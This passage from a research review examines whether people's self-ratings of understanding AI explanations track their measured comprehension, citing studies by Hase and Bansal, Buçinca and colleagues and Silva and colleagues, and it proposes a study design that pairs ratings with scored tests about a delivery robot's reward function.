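| Edits that would change the prediction | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only the largest change in accuracy, for feature weights in the income task, was significant. People also rated that explanation highest, so a researcher who relied on ratings would have chosen well. But in the same task, people rated the combined explanation almost as highly, although it barely changed their accuracy.

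Hase and Bansal then looked at individual ratings in a test where people predicted how the model would respond to an edited input. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 points for reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 points for income. They found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but note that they haven't shown there is no association. An effect of 5 points per step, which both intervals include, would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, so the ratings could be useless or quite informative.

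How well ratings track comprehension may depend on the accuracy of the explanation. In the curve-prediction study by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only among people whose heat maps were fully correct. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty, which is when a researcher most needs a warning.

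### Liking an explanation and catching mistakes

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do better with the explanations they prefer. A simulated AI judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, and the AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases.

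In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, which is the usual test of whether someone understands a model. In the second, 65 people judged the plates themselves, with help from the AI's recommendation and explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
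| Judging the food: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the food preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's mistakes significantly more often with the similar plates (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people accepted the AI's recommendation because the lists were too demanding to check, and that the AI may have seemed more competent when its explanations required more thinking.

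Ratings did reflect the larger contrast between seeing an explanation and seeing none. Another 19 people, who received recommendations without explanations, agreed less strongly that they understood how the AI made its recommendations (3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for people who saw explanations). They also judged fewer plates correctly (68%, compared with 74%). But ratings of understanding did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, despite the 15-point gap when the AI was wrong.

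This experiment measured how well people worked with an AI, and catching the AI's errors depends partly on knowing about food. Someone could understand how the AI reached its verdict and still not notice that it had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries. The study is therefore stronger evidence against choosing explanations by which ones people prefer than against self-rated understanding in general.

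In a third study by Buçinca and colleagues, 11 people did the judging task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had when predicting the AI. The researchers think that having to talk made participants examine the explanations more carefully. Anyone who uses thinking aloud to find out what people believe about an agent should compare the test scores of people who did and didn't think aloud.

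### Confidence among users of recent AI systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern people who use AI to do a task, and they don't all find overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, most of them after working with an AI assistant. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.53 questions among people who had used the assistant without added feedback and by 0.93 among people who had worked without AI. Differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.219).

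Participants' confidence in individual answers also helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.70 after using the assistant alone and 0.75 without AI, both well above the 0.5 expected by chance. These averages leave out about 300 people who got every question right or every question wrong, because an AUC can't be calculated without both kinds of answer. The study also asked people to judge their own knowledge of a task. Judging what an AI is optimising may be harder, because people have less experience of finding out whether they were right.

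Other recent work is less reassuring. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which AI tools reduced people's general overconfidence but sometimes made their assessments of their own performance less precise. This resembles moving from the third row of the earlier table towards the second. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes studies in which people credited themselves with knowledge that came from an external system. Similarly, a person who can ask a chatbot why the delivery robot turned left may feel they already know the reason.

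People can also misjudge their own habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would. Using AI saved no significant amount of time, and those who worked without it reported slightly less mental effort.

Higher self-rated understanding does not necessarily mean better comprehension. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their perceived understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reviews research on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for an AI to decide differently. People consistently rate these explanations favourably, but several studies found no improvement on objective tests. In the paper's own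 experiment, counterfactuals that gave a range of alternative values improved understanding, but those that gave a single value had no significant effect.

Wording alone may account for some of the ratings. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the answers' actual accuracy. When the researchers matched the style of each explanation to the model's own confidence, people's confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People evidently take cues from how sure an explanation sounds, so a confident explanation of a reward function could raise their confidence without improving their predictions of the agent's behaviour.

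### The case for ratings

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence here for a questionnaire. The questionnaire's 30 statements cover whether an agent's reasoning is clear, whether its explanations are useful, and whether people could reproduce its decisions. One is "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process". Mixing positive and negative statements makes it harder to get a high score by agreeing with everything.

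In the main part of the study, a virtual agent advised 286 people as they answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and its advice was wrong five times. Each group saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The questionnaire score correlated with trust in the agent (0.56), how socially competent the agent seemed (0.43), and how many questions people got right (0.15, p = 0.01).

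The correlation with accuracy is evidence that ratings and performance can go together, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Doing well may also have raised the ratings, because participants saw the correct answer and their running total after every question, which gave those with high scores a reason to rate the explanations favourably. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, although the ratings did. Since the agent was right more often than not, people could score well by using its advice sensibly without knowing how it worked.

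The stronger correlations are between questionnaires that the same people filled in one after another. Someone who liked the agent would probably rate it favourably on all of them. Oddly, people who had seen no explanations averaged 158 out of 210 points on a questionnaire largely about explanations, while people who had seen tables of probabilities averaged 145. Perhaps the first group was rating the agent's suggestions alone, or the tables confused the second group.

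Ratings have another use even if they don't measure comprehension, because an explanation helps only if people read it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations and follow its advice. In the second driving study by Amitai and colleagues, just over half of the participants liked the most effective combination of explanations least, and they might have closed it if they weren't being paid to take part.

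This argument is plausible but needs its own test. Silva's study found no detectable relationship between ratings and how often people accepted the agent's advice, right or wrong, but accepting advice isn't the same as reading an explanation. A direct test would make the explanation optional, record how often people opened it and for how long, and check whether earlier ratings predicted either.

### Collecting ratings beside a scored test

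A self-rating is most believable when people have had something to judge themselves by, such as an attempt to explain the agent or predict its behaviour. It also helps to describe the levels, as Chromik and colleagues did, and to match each level to a test. For the delivery robot, the scale might look like this:

| Level | What the person says they can do | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name what the robot gains or loses points for | Pick the features from a list with decoys |
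| 4 | Say which of these matter more | Rank the features and say whether the robot seeks or avoids each one |
| 7 | Work out its route on a new map | Draw routes on maps with close trade-offs |

An owner who chooses level 4 and then ranks steps above mud has made a specific mistake. Researchers could not identify that mistake from a low self-rating on "I understand how it works."

The order of the questions also matters. People should rate their understanding three times: after seeing the explanation, after describing the reward function in their own words, and after taking the test but before seeing any results. Some participants should skip the written description, so that researchers can separate the effect of writing it from the effect of being asked repeatedly. Others should skip all the ratings, in case thinking about their confidence changes how people answer.

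Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with every prediction. Percentages are better than labels because researchers can use them to calculate overconfidence and the Brier score. On a question with four options, the scale should start at 25%, labelled as a pure guess. Otherwise some people will use 50% to mean they have no idea.

A control group would also be useful, given an explanation that sounds helpful but contains no information about the agent, such as "the robot chose this route because it was the best one". If this group's ratings rise as much as those of people who saw the real weights, the increase comes from receiving an explanation, whatever its content. Comparing the two groups' test scores would then show whether the weights taught people anything.

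Researchers should compare ratings with scores for each person, and separately for each explanation. An average can look well calibrated when half the participants are overconfident and the other half are underconfident. When a robot is about to go into service, researchers should look for people who are sure of their predictions and wrong about the same kind of map, because they are unlikely to ask for help before the robot surprises them.
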